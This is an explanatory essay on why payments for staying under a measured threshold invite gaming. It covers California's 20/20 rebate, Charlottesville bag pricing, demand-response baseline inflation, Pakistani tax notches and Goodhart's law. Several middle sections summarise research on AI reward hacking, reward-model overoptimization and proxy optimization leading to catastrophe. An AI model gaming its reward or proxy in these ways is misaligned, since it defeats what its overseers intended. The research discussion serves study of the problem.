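If agents continue to make false cuts under a flat rate, the payer can still choose how high to set the rate. Suppose each unit of real reduction prevents harm worth 5. If false cuts were impossible, the best rate would be 5, because agents would then earn exactly what their cuts were worth to everyone else.

When agents can make false cuts, a rate of p leads each agent to prevent 5p/4 of harm and spend 5p²/8 of effort, most of it on false cuts. The payment cancels out because the agent gains what the payer loses. Harm prevented minus effort spent is largest at a rate of 1, where it is about 0.6 per agent, and falls to zero at a rate of 2. At a rate of 5, each agent prevents 6.25 of harm but spends 15.6 of effort, so the group would be better off with no scheme. The best rate is one fifth of the value of the harm, which is the same as the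 share of cuts that are real.

This is a simple case of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. The measures can also respond to things the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounts. They were trying to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when employers have good measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives.

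Their answer depends on how workers divide their attention. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or writing. A worker paid by the piece may produce more but take worse care of the machines. The case for rewarding one task therefore weakens as the tasks competing with it for the worker's time become harder to measure, and sometimes it is best to offer no reward at all. In the model above, false cuts waste effort but do not crowd out real ones. If the engineer had only forty hours a week for both, a higher reward for low readings could reduce the real cut.

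Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that franchise owners face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores get no incentive pay. They attribute the difference to ownership. A manager with a sales bonus might let the store's long-term value decline, but an owner would bear that loss. This fits their theory, but the two groups also differ in other ways, including their willingness to take risks.

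They also suggest redesigning jobs instead of changing pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives, and the rest to another with weak ones. A utility charging a factory can't easily do the same, because the factory decides who handles the meter and who handles the machinery.

### Targets that follow results

So far the threshold has been fixed, but in practice officials often base next year's target on this year's result, so an agent that does very well this year faces a harder target next year. Bevan and Hood, writing about English health targets, call this the ratchet effect and trace it to Soviet factories. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) repeats a factory saying that Bevan and Hood quote: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%."

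The ratchet can remove most of an incentive. Suppose a scheme pays $10 for each unit a factory uses below last year's reading. If the factory uses one unit less this year, it earns an extra $10. Next year its baseline is one unit lower, so it earns $10 less. At an interest rate of 5%, the saving is worth about 48 cents to the factory.

The possibility that a threshold will tighten gives agents another reason to gather just below it. An agent that can easily get 20 units below a fixed threshold has no reason to avoid doing so. If the threshold may tighten, the agent has a reason to stop just below it and use up its remaining slack. Some of the users just below the threshold may therefore have raised their readings to get there.

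Bevan and Hood list two effects from the Soviet system besides the ratchet. Threshold effects are the crowding of results around a target, as in the model. Output distortions occur when people meet a target by neglecting whatever isn't measured, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers. For example, when English hospitals had to limit waiting times in emergency departments, some canceled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, according to Thomas and Uminsky's summary. The patients whose operations were canceled did not appear in the emergency figures.

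### Estimating the size of the pile

Economists have spent more effort measuring bunching in income taxes than in energy or health care, mainly because tax offices have millions of precise records. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the method, which compares people's actual readings with an estimate of what those readings would have been without the threshold. Researchers have begun to apply it in other fields.

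Take the earlier example of a $50 discount for staying within 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. An economist first counts households in narrow bands of use. The economist then sets aside the bands near 900, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and extends the curve across the missing part. With made-up data, the result might look like this:

| Monthly use (kWh) | Expected households | Observed households | Difference |
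|---|---|---|---|
| 841–860 | 1,030 | 1,030 | 0 |
| 861–880 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |
| 881–900 | 990 | 1,590 | +600 |
| 901–920 | 970 | 630 | −340 |
| 921–940 | 950 | 770 | −180 |
| 941–960 | 930 | 850 | −80 |
| 961–980 | 910 | 910 | 0 |

There are 600 more households than expected just below the threshold, and 600 fewer above it. The smooth curve has about 49 households per kilowatt-hour near 900 kWh, so the excess is as large as it would be if every household up to about 12 kWh above the threshold had moved down to it and no others had moved.

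*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) applied this reasoning to kinks in the US income tax, where the rate on each additional dollar changes. In theory, the size of the pile at a kink is proportional to how strongly people's income responds to tax rates, so economists can estimate that response from the pile. There is no gap above the kink, because people with higher incomes also earn a little less and fill the space.

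A notch also creates a gap just above the threshold. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) uses this gap to study taxpayers in Pakistan, where crossing into a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. For self-employed people, one notch at 300,000 rupees raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one rupee more added about 7,500 rupees in tax. Nobody should choose an income slightly above such a notch, since they could work less and take home more.

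Of the people expected in these ranges, 50 to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners were still there. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to obstacles such as inattention, confusion about the rules and the difficulty of changing one's hours. They estimated that without these obstacles the piles would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners.

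Notches can affect people who hardly respond to ordinary tax rates. Kleven and Waseem estimated that most of the notches for the self-employed would reduce reported earnings by 5 to 15% among those who responded, once they overcame the obstacles to doing so. They also estimated that raising what a person keeps from each additional rupee by 10% would usually increase earnings by only about 0.5 to 3%. In 2008, Pakistan gave wage earners an alternative schedule that effectively replaced their notches with kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, except for a small amount where a separate rule about filing tax returns still applied. The new kinks produced little or no bunching, even though the tax rates on additional income were high.

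### Why the estimate can be wrong

The calculation depends on the smooth curve, which nobody observed. People may have had another reason to be near the threshold. Nearly 60% of self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan reported incomes in even thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem had to measure the piles at similar round numbers without a notch and allow for them. In the household example, if a developer had built 300 identical apartments that each used about 890 kWh, half of the apparent response could have been there before the rebate.

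Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, showed that fitting the curve better would not solve this problem. A pile at a kink may be large because people respond strongly to tax, or because many people would have wanted an income in that range anyway, and the size of the pile alone cannot distinguish the two. In their example, the same distribution of incomes was consistent with responses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, depending on people's preferences in the range hidden by the kink. Economists have to assume the shape of those preferences to get a single estimate, or assume limits on that shape to get a range.

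The size of the pile at a notch has the same weakness. The gap above it provides more information, but Blomquist and colleagues note that estimating the strength of the response from the gap requires assuming a particular mathematical form for people's preferences. Their criticism does not undermine the basic finding that people respond, because if preferences vary smoothly, a pile exactly at a kink means that at least some people changed their income because of the tax.

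People can respond to a threshold without producing a visible pile, so the lack of a pile is weaker evidence that they are ignoring it. Grant points out that when people cannot predict their exact readings, random errors smooth out the edge at the threshold. Households trying to stay under 900 kWh without a live display might end up anywhere from 850 to 950. In Texas, the threshold is in time rather than in the amount used, so there is no pile to look for. An economist would instead compare use during likely peak hours with use at similar times on other days.

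### Real and false bunching

A pile also looks the same whether users made real cuts or false ones. In the model, five agents move to the threshold and leave a gap five units wide. If false cuts were impossible and real cuts cost 0.4a² instead of 2a², the same five agents would take part and move just as far. The pile, the gap and the payout of 50 would be identical, but harm would fall by 12.5 instead of 2.5. Refining the smooth curve could not distinguish the two cases.

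The setting sometimes shows whether people changed their behavior or only the measurement. The distance was fixed and the organizers kept the time, so the runners who finished just inside 24 hours did run faster. Taxpayers, however, can change what they report as well as what they earn. At the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low earners in the United States, Saez found clear bunching only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. This suggests false reporting but does not prove it, because self-employed people can also change how much they work more easily than employees can.

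Kleven and Waseem could go further because employers in Pakistan also report their employees' wages to the government. An employee can claim a false deduction alone but needs the employer's help to understate a salary. The bunching in wages was about two-thirds as large as the bunching in taxable income, so they concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. The real share would be smaller if employers and employees colluded, which they could not rule out. It would be larger if some employees with other income worked less without ending up at the threshold in wages alone.

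Pakistani taxpayers also moved income between categories. The law taxed people as wage earners if less than half of their income came from self-employment. Everyone else paid the much higher rates for the self-employed. Excluding people who reported exactly half, Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below the 50% line and fewer above it. Some may really have changed jobs or hours, but others could have qualified for the lower rates by relabeling the same income.

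For the English emergency departments, the second measurement was a survey. Thomas and Uminsky report that official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, or may start counting earlier than the hospital does, for instance while still in an ambulance outside.

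## When does a low reading stop meaning low harm?

A low reading is useful only as evidence of low harm. To explain how that evidence can fail, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who accepts every case where a measure passes a cut-off, so their basic model is already a threshold scheme. Their four variants of Goodhart's law produce different patterns in the readings.

### Passing by luck

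The "regressional" variant of Goodhart's law can arise from random error alone. A reading combines the real saving with some noise, so the best readings tend to be ones in which noise exaggerated the saving.

Suppose a scheme rewards households that use at least 20% less electricity than last year. If each household's use changes by chance from year to year, following a bell curve centered on no change with a standard deviation of 20%, then about 16% of households will get the reward without trying, because a 20% fall is only one standard deviation below the average.

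These lucky winners show an average reduction of about 30%. If each year's use varies independently around a steady level, half of that reduction came from an unusually high baseline year and half from an unusually low year after it. Their use should therefore rise again the following year by about 15% of its normal level, which would be evidence that they won by luck.

Now suppose that 10 households in every 100 really cut their use by 20%, with the same noise in the readings. Five of them meet the target, along with 14 of the other 90, so about a quarter of the rewards go to real savers. With this kind of noise, a stricter target still increases that share, to about 44% for a 40% target, but eight of the ten real savers would then miss out.

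*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to counter, because a statistician can allow for the noise. An official who knows that 16% of households would have passed anyway can subtract them from the 19% who did, but the scheme still has to pay everyone who passed.

### Readings outside the usual range

In the "extremal" variant, readings and harm move together over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind is stronger than they were designed for.

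A household whose electricity use falls by 10% has probably been more careful, but one whose use falls by 95% has probably moved out and is using electricity at another address. An official would see that lower readings matched real savings in a trial but stopped matching them among the households with the largest drops. Unlike households whose use was low by chance, these households would not necessarily return to higher readings the next year.

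According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization in AI training pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. If officials set a resource-use threshold at a level few users had reached before, a low reading may similarly stop meaning low harm.

### Changing the sign and not the cause

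The "causal" variant occurs when someone acts on a measure that was only a sign of the harm. On hot, still days in Texas, high afternoon demand might be a good warning of an evening shortage. The site described earlier, which switches off at five and catches up at nine, would weaken the warning without easing the shortage.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but a model does not become more informative just by learning to write longer answers.

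An official could look for gaming by separating users who were always below the threshold from those who recently dropped below it. The first group should still do little harm, while the second group's readings would have fallen without a matching fall in harm. This problem would not arise if the official only identified users with low readings and gave nobody a reason to lower theirs.

### When someone is trying to pass

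The "adversarial" variant requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Lincoln's inflated baseline is a clearer case.

Changing the size of the reward helps distinguish manipulation from luck. If the reward doubled, the share of households that qualify by luck would stay at 16%, but more people would be willing to manipulate a reading. Manipulated readings would also tend to bunch just below the threshold.

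*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The first objection applies to thresholds, since someone trying to pass one can exploit any of the other variants. For example, a household could wait to join a savings scheme until after a year of high use, when its use would usually fall anyway. Its readings would look the same as those of a household that joined after such a year by chance.

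### Why the largest errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens as a cut-off becomes stricter. They treat the measure as the sum of the true goal and an error. In a resource scheme, the measured saving would be the real saving plus a false part. They then keep only the cases with the highest measure. The result depends on the "tail" of each distribution, meaning how quickly very large values become rare.

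In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 households really save 20% and the rest save nothing. Ten meters have broken and read zero, one of them in a saver's home. If the target is 15%, 109 households meet it, and their average real saving is 18%. If the target is 50%, only the ten households with broken meters meet it, and their average real saving is 2%. That is also the average for all 1,000 households, so the stricter target does no better than choosing households at random.

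El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a more general version. In their model, the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are uncommon but not negligible. As the cut-off tightens, the goal's average value rises and then falls back to its level without selection.

The highest readings can start to come from the worst cases. Suppose the cut-off is a measured saving of 50 units, and errors above any given size average 1.5 times that size. A household that really saved 20 units needs an error of at least 30 to pass. If it passes, its error averages 45 and its reading averages 65. A household that saved nothing needs an error of at least 50, so if it passes, its reading averages 75 and it looks better than the household that saved 20.

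Errors that follow a bell curve are much less dangerous. If the goal also follows a bell curve, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected cases still falls toward zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly, and the average value of the goal keeps rising. When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail, and extreme readings are excellent evidence of extreme goal values if the goal's tail is heavier.

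The difference between power-law and bell-curve errors is large in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the errors follow a power law, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be used to select fewer than the top 49% of cases. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, their rough rule would allow a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to be used to select about one case in 50 billion. A scheme's designers can't tell from the correlation alone which rule applies.

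### When errors depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful when people choose how much to game. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a worst case without it, in which the largest errors are most likely where the goal is worst. Tightening the cut-off then makes the average goal worse without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance everywhere.

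*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two kinds of dependence between real and false savings. In the first, both follow bell curves. Suppose real savings have a variance of 4 and false savings a variance of 1. If the two are unrelated, the paper's formula implies that about 80% of the measured saving among households that pass a very strict target is real. This share equals the square of the correlation between measured and real savings, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that stricter selection does not change it. If real and false savings tend to rise together, with a covariance of 1, the real share falls to about 71%. If households that really save more tend to fake less, with a covariance of −1, it rises to 100%.

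In the second case, large power-law errors accompanied small values of the goal, and stricter selection drove the goal toward zero. The goal fell faster when the errors had a lighter tail. Heavier tails were worse in the earlier case, which assumed that the errors were independent of the goal, so designers need to know how the errors relate to the goal as well as how large they get.

Measured cuts can also correlate perfectly with real cuts even when most of the measured reduction is false. In the quadratic-cost model, participants' real and false cuts rise in proportion, so the correlation is perfect although only one fifth of the measured reduction is real.

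Researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI. Developers often train a language model on a reward learned from human judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that when errors in the reward have light tails, loosening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful. When the errors have heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they warned that future ones might not. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues that stronger optimization of general-purpose AI increasingly selects models with large errors.

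### Can any proxy be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether improving a proxy could ever make the true result worse. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trying to earn rewards. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

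One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can freely include random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that does neither.

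They point out that even a simple step function can be hackable. The earlier $50 discount for using no more than 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month is a step function. If households use the same amount every month, one that uses more never earns a larger discount than one that uses less. But this can change when use varies. Suppose one household uses 890 kWh every month, while another uses 700 kWh in half of its months and 950 kWh in the rest. The second household uses less on average, at 825 kWh a month, but its discount averages $25 a month instead of $50. If harm depends on total use, the household that does more harm gets the larger discount, although every reading is accurate.

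This definition only requires that a bad pair of policies exists, even though the agent might never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do great good. For example, it would count a policy under which a robot learning to wash dishes solves climate change by accident, which is unlikely to happen.

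Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, a corrected reward will not be hackable.

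Under the looser definition, nobody hacks the scheme in the quadratic-cost model, because harm still falls, though each unit of reduction costs more than twice as much. A government might reasonably care about that cost, so proving that a proxy is unhackable in this sense would not show whether it is worth paying for.

### Optimizing too far

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agents optimized the proxy harder.

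That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and the proxies, so it does not predict how often real schemes will fail. But it shows that a decline can happen without measurement error or an opponent.

The explanation is geometric. The policies available to an agent form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward points in some direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the shape and follows the proxy will improve both until it reaches a side. The agent can then only move along that side, and the direction that most improves the proxy may reduce the true reward.

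A low reading may stop meaning low harm when a household runs out of easy savings. Turning off unneeded lights reduces both the reading and the harm. Once the lights are off, the easiest way to lower the reading further may be to charge the car at work, where the household's meter does not record it.

Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping training before the true reward declines. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it stops training when the proxy's gain, relative to the change in behavior, drops below a level set by that limit. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If the actual angle is larger than the limit, the rule may not prevent a decline.

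A cut-off at 900 kWh is a much cruder stopping rule than theirs because it depends on the level of the reading, not on how quickly the reading is still improving. A wasteful household might reach 900 kWh with plenty of real savings left, while a frugal one might have none left at 950 kWh.

More recent work describes both milder and more severe outcomes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward for a legal-reasoning model climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the extra optimization was wasted but not clearly harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. It also shows that a suitable proxy can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

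### The case for a cut-off

A threshold might limit how far people push a reading down. AI researchers use the word "satisficing" for accepting a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A household that has met a 900 kWh threshold earns nothing more for reaching 100 kWh, so it has little reason to pursue extreme readings, where a proxy is least reliable.

A threshold also limits how much it is worth spending on a false cut. Suppose a household could spend $60 on a trick that hides 800 kWh. At a flat rate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn $80 and make a profit. Under the threshold scheme, it could earn no more than $50 and would lose money.

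But small, cheap tricks are more attractive under a threshold. Suppose it costs $30 to hide 10 kWh. Doing so would earn only $1 at the flat rate, but under the threshold it would earn a household at 910 kWh $50. So whether a threshold or a flat rate is better depends partly on whether users have access to large, expensive tricks or small, cheap ones.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a more careful way of limiting optimization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, introduced it in *New paper* (2015) as a response to AI systems whose goals leave out something their operators care about. A quantilizer starts with a range of actions people trust, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction.

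A factory might list 1,000 schedules it has used before and choose at random from the 100 that used the least electricity. If one of the 1,000 was dangerous, perhaps because it left a cooling system off, the chance of choosing it would be at most 1 in 100. An agent looking for the lowest reading would choose it every time if it used the least electricity. In general, choosing at random from the lowest tenth can make any action at most ten times as likely as choosing at random from the whole list, so the expected harm can rise at most tenfold.

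This guarantee relies on the original list being reasonably safe. *When to use quantilization* explains the assumption that people may forget to mention some failures in the reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the factory had been leaving the cooling off for years, the quantilizer would often leave it off too.

An ordinary threshold has neither the trusted list nor the random choice, so users can pick whichever way of passing is easiest, including a false one that nobody has tried before. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models a satisficer as someone who accepts a certain average shortfall from the best result and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a person behaves exactly like a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which tends to choose better options but does not always do so. Karwowski and colleagues used this kind of agent to represent weaker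 optimization. But a user who always picks the easiest way to pass is not random in this sense.

### The case against

Critics doubt that a strong optimizer would stop at the threshold. If its reading is uncertain, a little more of what Grant calls "precautionary effort" will always improve its chance of passing. Suppose the reward is $10 and the reading has a standard deviation of 2 units. An agent that aims 4 units below the threshold then passes about 97.7% of the time. Aiming 6 units below raises this to 99.87%, which is worth another 21 cents. Aiming 8 units below adds about 1 cent more.

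Most households would not bother with the last two units. But if the reward were $10 million, those units would be worth about $13,000, and an agent that could make false cuts almost for free would keep making them. It might also try to control the meter, which would remove the uncertainty.

Whether a satisficer behaves this way depends on how its goal is defined. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips. If it only needs the expected number to be nine, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If it maximizes a reward that stops rising at the target, it may keep recounting its paperclips to make sure it has nine. A payment for being under a threshold creates the second kind of goal, because any increase in the agent's chance of passing raises its expected payment.

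Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, found a similar split in a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They showed that several satisficing versions of this problem are equivalent to ordinary maximizing problems. Under one objective the agent keeps exploring its options indefinitely, while under another it explores only a finite number of times. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* instead proposes an agent that tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so that it gains nothing by overshooting.

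Defenders of cut-offs have a strong case when lower readings around the threshold have reliably meant less harm, and when lowering the reading without reducing harm would take more money or effort than the reward is worth. It also helps if users can see an accurate reading before the measurement window closes, because they then have no reason to lower it further just to be sure of passing. A household with an ordinary meter and $50 at stake may well meet these conditions. Critics have the stronger case when a great deal depends on passing and the agent can either influence the measurement or easily try thousands of ways to lower the reading.

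## What happens when households and firms are paid for using less than a target?

In the summer of 2005, California's three largest investor-owned electricity companies gave customers 20% off their summer bills if they used at least 20% less electricity than in the summer of 2004. The offer, known as the 20/20 rebate, dated from the electricity crisis of 2001. A threshold should have worked well here, because households had ordinary meters, the sums at stake were modest, and monthly bills showed customers how much more they had to cut their use. About 8% of customers earned the rebate, at a cost of about $25 million.

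### California's 20/20 rebate

Some households would have used 20% less without the offer, so the number of rebates is weak evidence that it worked. Ito (2015), in *Asymmetric Incentives in Subsidies*, counted such households in years with no rebate. Among customers of Southern California Edison, one of the three companies, 14.3% cut their summer use by more than 20% between 2003 and 2004, when the second summer was cooler. Between 1999 and 2000, when the second summer was warmer, 6.8% did. The 8% who earned the rebate in 2005 lies between these figures, so as many households might have cut their use by 20% without it.

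To separate luck from effort, Ito used the rebate's eligibility rule. Edison enrolled everyone who had opened an account by 5 June 2004 and nobody who opened one later. It did not announce the rebate until spring 2005, so no one could have timed a move to qualify. People who moved in on 4 June should therefore be much like those who moved in on 7 June, except that only the earlier group could earn the rebate. Ito used a regression discontinuity design, comparing accounts opened up to 90 days before the cut-off with those opened up to 90 days after. The comparison allowed for new customers gradually using more electricity as they settle in.

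In hot inland areas, the eligible households used about 4% less. On the coast, they saved an estimated 0.1%, and the data were precise enough to rule out a saving of 1% or more. July highs average 108°F in inland Palm Springs and 73°F in coastal Santa Barbara. A household that runs an air conditioner all summer can turn it down, but one that hardly uses it has no easy way to save 20%. Households in poorer areas also responded more.

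Edison paid out $10.6 million in rebates, $9.4 million (88%) of it on the coast. Nearly all of the coastal money rewarded reductions that would have happened without the offer. The rebates cost 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) saved inland, 94.5 cents on the coast and 17.5 cents overall. Supplying a kWh cost about 13.4 cents on average. Adding about $4 million for administration and advertising raises the overall cost to 24.1 cents per kWh saved. The coastal figure is very uncertain because it is the rebates divided by a saving that might be zero.

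The inland figure may be misleading in a different way. Since the rebate was a fifth of the bill, $1.25 million of inland rebates implies bills of about $6.25 million, or about 48 million kWh at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ito's estimate of the inland saving is 50.6 million kWh. If the households that earned rebates had made the whole saving, they would have had to cut their use by half. Either the estimate is too high, or many inland households saved electricity but missed the target and got nothing, while the scheme paid people on the coast who had made no effort.

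Ito also found signs that households far from the 20% target gave up. Most of the inland saving came from households fairly close to the target, with no clear effect on households at or above the median change in use. But those who did respond seem to have made lasting changes. Inland households that had been eligible for the rebate still used 4 to 5% less in the summers of 2006, 2007 and 2008, after the reward had ended, so they probably hadn't just shifted their use elsewhere for one summer. Counting the later savings lowers the inland cost to 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

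Gaming caused very little of the waste in California. A household that had guests in 2004 and went on vacation in 2005 could honestly collect the rebate without trying to save anything. The companies recovered the cost from other customers through later price increases. Edison's rebates came to about 0.11 cents per kilowatt-hour its customers used that summer, which few of them would have noticed.

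### Charging for garbage by the bag

Residents of Charlottesville, Virginia, could lower a reading more easily, by compressing their garbage. On 1 July 1992 the city began charging 80 cents for each 32-gallon bag or can it collected. Residents paid by putting a sticker on each bag, according to an early version of the main study, *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection* (1994). A sticker cost the same however tightly the bag was packed, so each bag worked as a small notch, and residents could avoid paying for another by fitting more into the one they had.

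Fullerton and Kinnaman (1996), in *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, measured the volume and weight of 75 households' garbage before and after they were charged by the bag. The average person put out 37% less garbage by volume, but only 14% less by weight. At those rates, a household that used to fill ten 20-pound bags would now fill 6.3 bags weighing about 27 pounds each. Garbage trucks compress what they collect, so a tightly packed bag probably takes up about as much landfill as the same garbage in two loose ones. If so, weight is a better guide than volume to the city's costs, and well over half of the measured reduction in volume came from packing bags more tightly.

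Some of the missing weight went into recycling, which rose by 16%, as the city presumably wanted. Some probably ended up in other people's dumpsters or by the roadside. Fullerton and Kinnaman estimated that illegal dumping might account for 28 to 43% of the reduction in garbage. If that range applies to the weight, dumping made up 4 to 6 of the 14 percentage points, and the real reduction was 8 to 10%, about a quarter the size of the 37% fall in volume.

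The dumping estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. Fullerton and Kinnaman had to rely on indirect measures because they couldn't weigh garbage that people dumped illegally. A before-and-after comparison of 75 households could also pick up other changes that happened around the same time. The gap between volume and weight is more reliable because both figures come from the same bags.

Charging by weight would have removed the reward for packing, but it would have made dumping more attractive to anyone with heavy waste.

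### Inflating the baseline

Californians heard about the rebate too late to change how much electricity they had used in 2004. Customers in demand-response programmes, which pay them to cut their use when the grid is under strain, often have more control over their baselines. These programmes can run for years, and they commonly estimate a customer's normal use by averaging its readings on recent, similar days. The payment depends on how far the customer's reading falls below that average when the grid operator asks for a cut.

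Suppose electricity costs 26 cents per kilowatt-hour and the programme pays 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour below the baseline. If the baseline is an average of five days, a customer can raise it by 1 kWh by wasting 1 kWh on each of those days, at a cost of $1.30. The customer then earns an extra 30 cents each time the programme pays for a cut, and so makes a profit if the same baseline applies to at least five cuts. If the customer gets some use from the extra electricity, fewer cuts can be enough.

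The Lincoln paper company did far better, receiving about $38 for every dollar it spent on inflating its baseline, by the federal regulator's figures. It didn't have to waste any electricity, because the power it bought from the grid only replaced what its own generator would have made. Rumford, the other paper company, used the same method. A household without a generator or a battery would have to find a use for the extra power.

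*Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) proposed a contract that lets customers state their own baselines but makes exaggeration expensive. The contract involves an aggregator, a company that combines many customers' cuts and sells them to the grid operator. Each customer announces a baseline and the lower level it would drop to if called on. The aggregator then chooses at random which customers to call.

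A customer that the aggregator doesn't call pays for its stated baseline or its actual use, whichever is higher. A customer that the aggregator calls pays for its actual use and earns a reward for each unit below its stated baseline. It also pays a penalty for each unit by which it misses the level it promised.

The best lie balances these two outcomes. Let r be the chance of a call, s the reward per kilowatt-hour, and x the amount by which the customer overstates its baseline. A called customer gains sx from the lie. An uncalled one has to pay for x kilowatt-hours that it didn't really want. It might as well use them, but each is worth less to it than the one before, so the loss is kx²/2, where k measures how quickly the value falls. The expected gain from lying is:

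rsx − (1 − r)kx²/2

This is largest when:

x = rs ÷ [(1 − r)k]

In Vuelvas and colleagues' example, a customer normally uses 8 kWh, the reward is 30 cents, the price is 26 cents, and k is 5 cents. With a 10% chance of a call, the customer overstates its baseline by 0.67 kWh, or about 8% by the paper's formula (the paper's text gives 11%). With a 40% chance, it overstates by 4 kWh, or 50%. If the chance is above about 46%, it claims the most it could use, 16 kWh. The overstatement shrinks to zero as the chance of a call approaches zero.

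But an honest baseline doesn't guarantee that total demand will fall. Suppose 1,000 such customers sign up and the aggregator calls 100 of them during a shortage. Those 100 each cut their use from 8 kWh to 2 kWh, saving 600 kWh. The other 900 each use 0.67 kWh more than normal, because they have to pay for it anyway, which adds 600 kWh and cancels the saving. By the paper's formulas, this happens whenever the chance of a call is below 46%, as long as customers have enough use to cut. The contract would work better if the aggregator called all the customers together on one day in ten, because the extra use would then fall on days when the grid had power to spare.

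### Paying farmers to pump less

Many Indian farmers have little reason to limit how long they run their irrigation pumps, because their electricity is free, heavily subsidized or sold at a flat rate. In *Conservation Payments*, Hagerty and Zucker (2025) tested whether payments could get farmers to pump less in a dry part of Gujarat where groundwater is declining. They installed meters to record the hours each pump ran, then randomly chose which farmers to pay. The final sample was 989 farmers.

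From January to March 2023, farmers in the paid group earned either 50 or 100 rupees ($0.60 or $1.20) for each hour by which their pumping fell below a monthly benchmark. Payments were capped at 4,000 rupees a month for a farmer with one well. Unlike California's rebate, this was a kink, so a farmer who pumped one hour less than the benchmark earned the reward for only that hour.

Farmers in the paid group ran their pumps for 10.4 fewer hours a month than unpaid farmers, who averaged 47 hours. This 22% reduction (95% confidence interval 12 to 33%) saved an estimated average of about 140 kWh of electricity a month per farmer. Harvest estimates from satellite images showed no sign of a decline, but they were imprecise.

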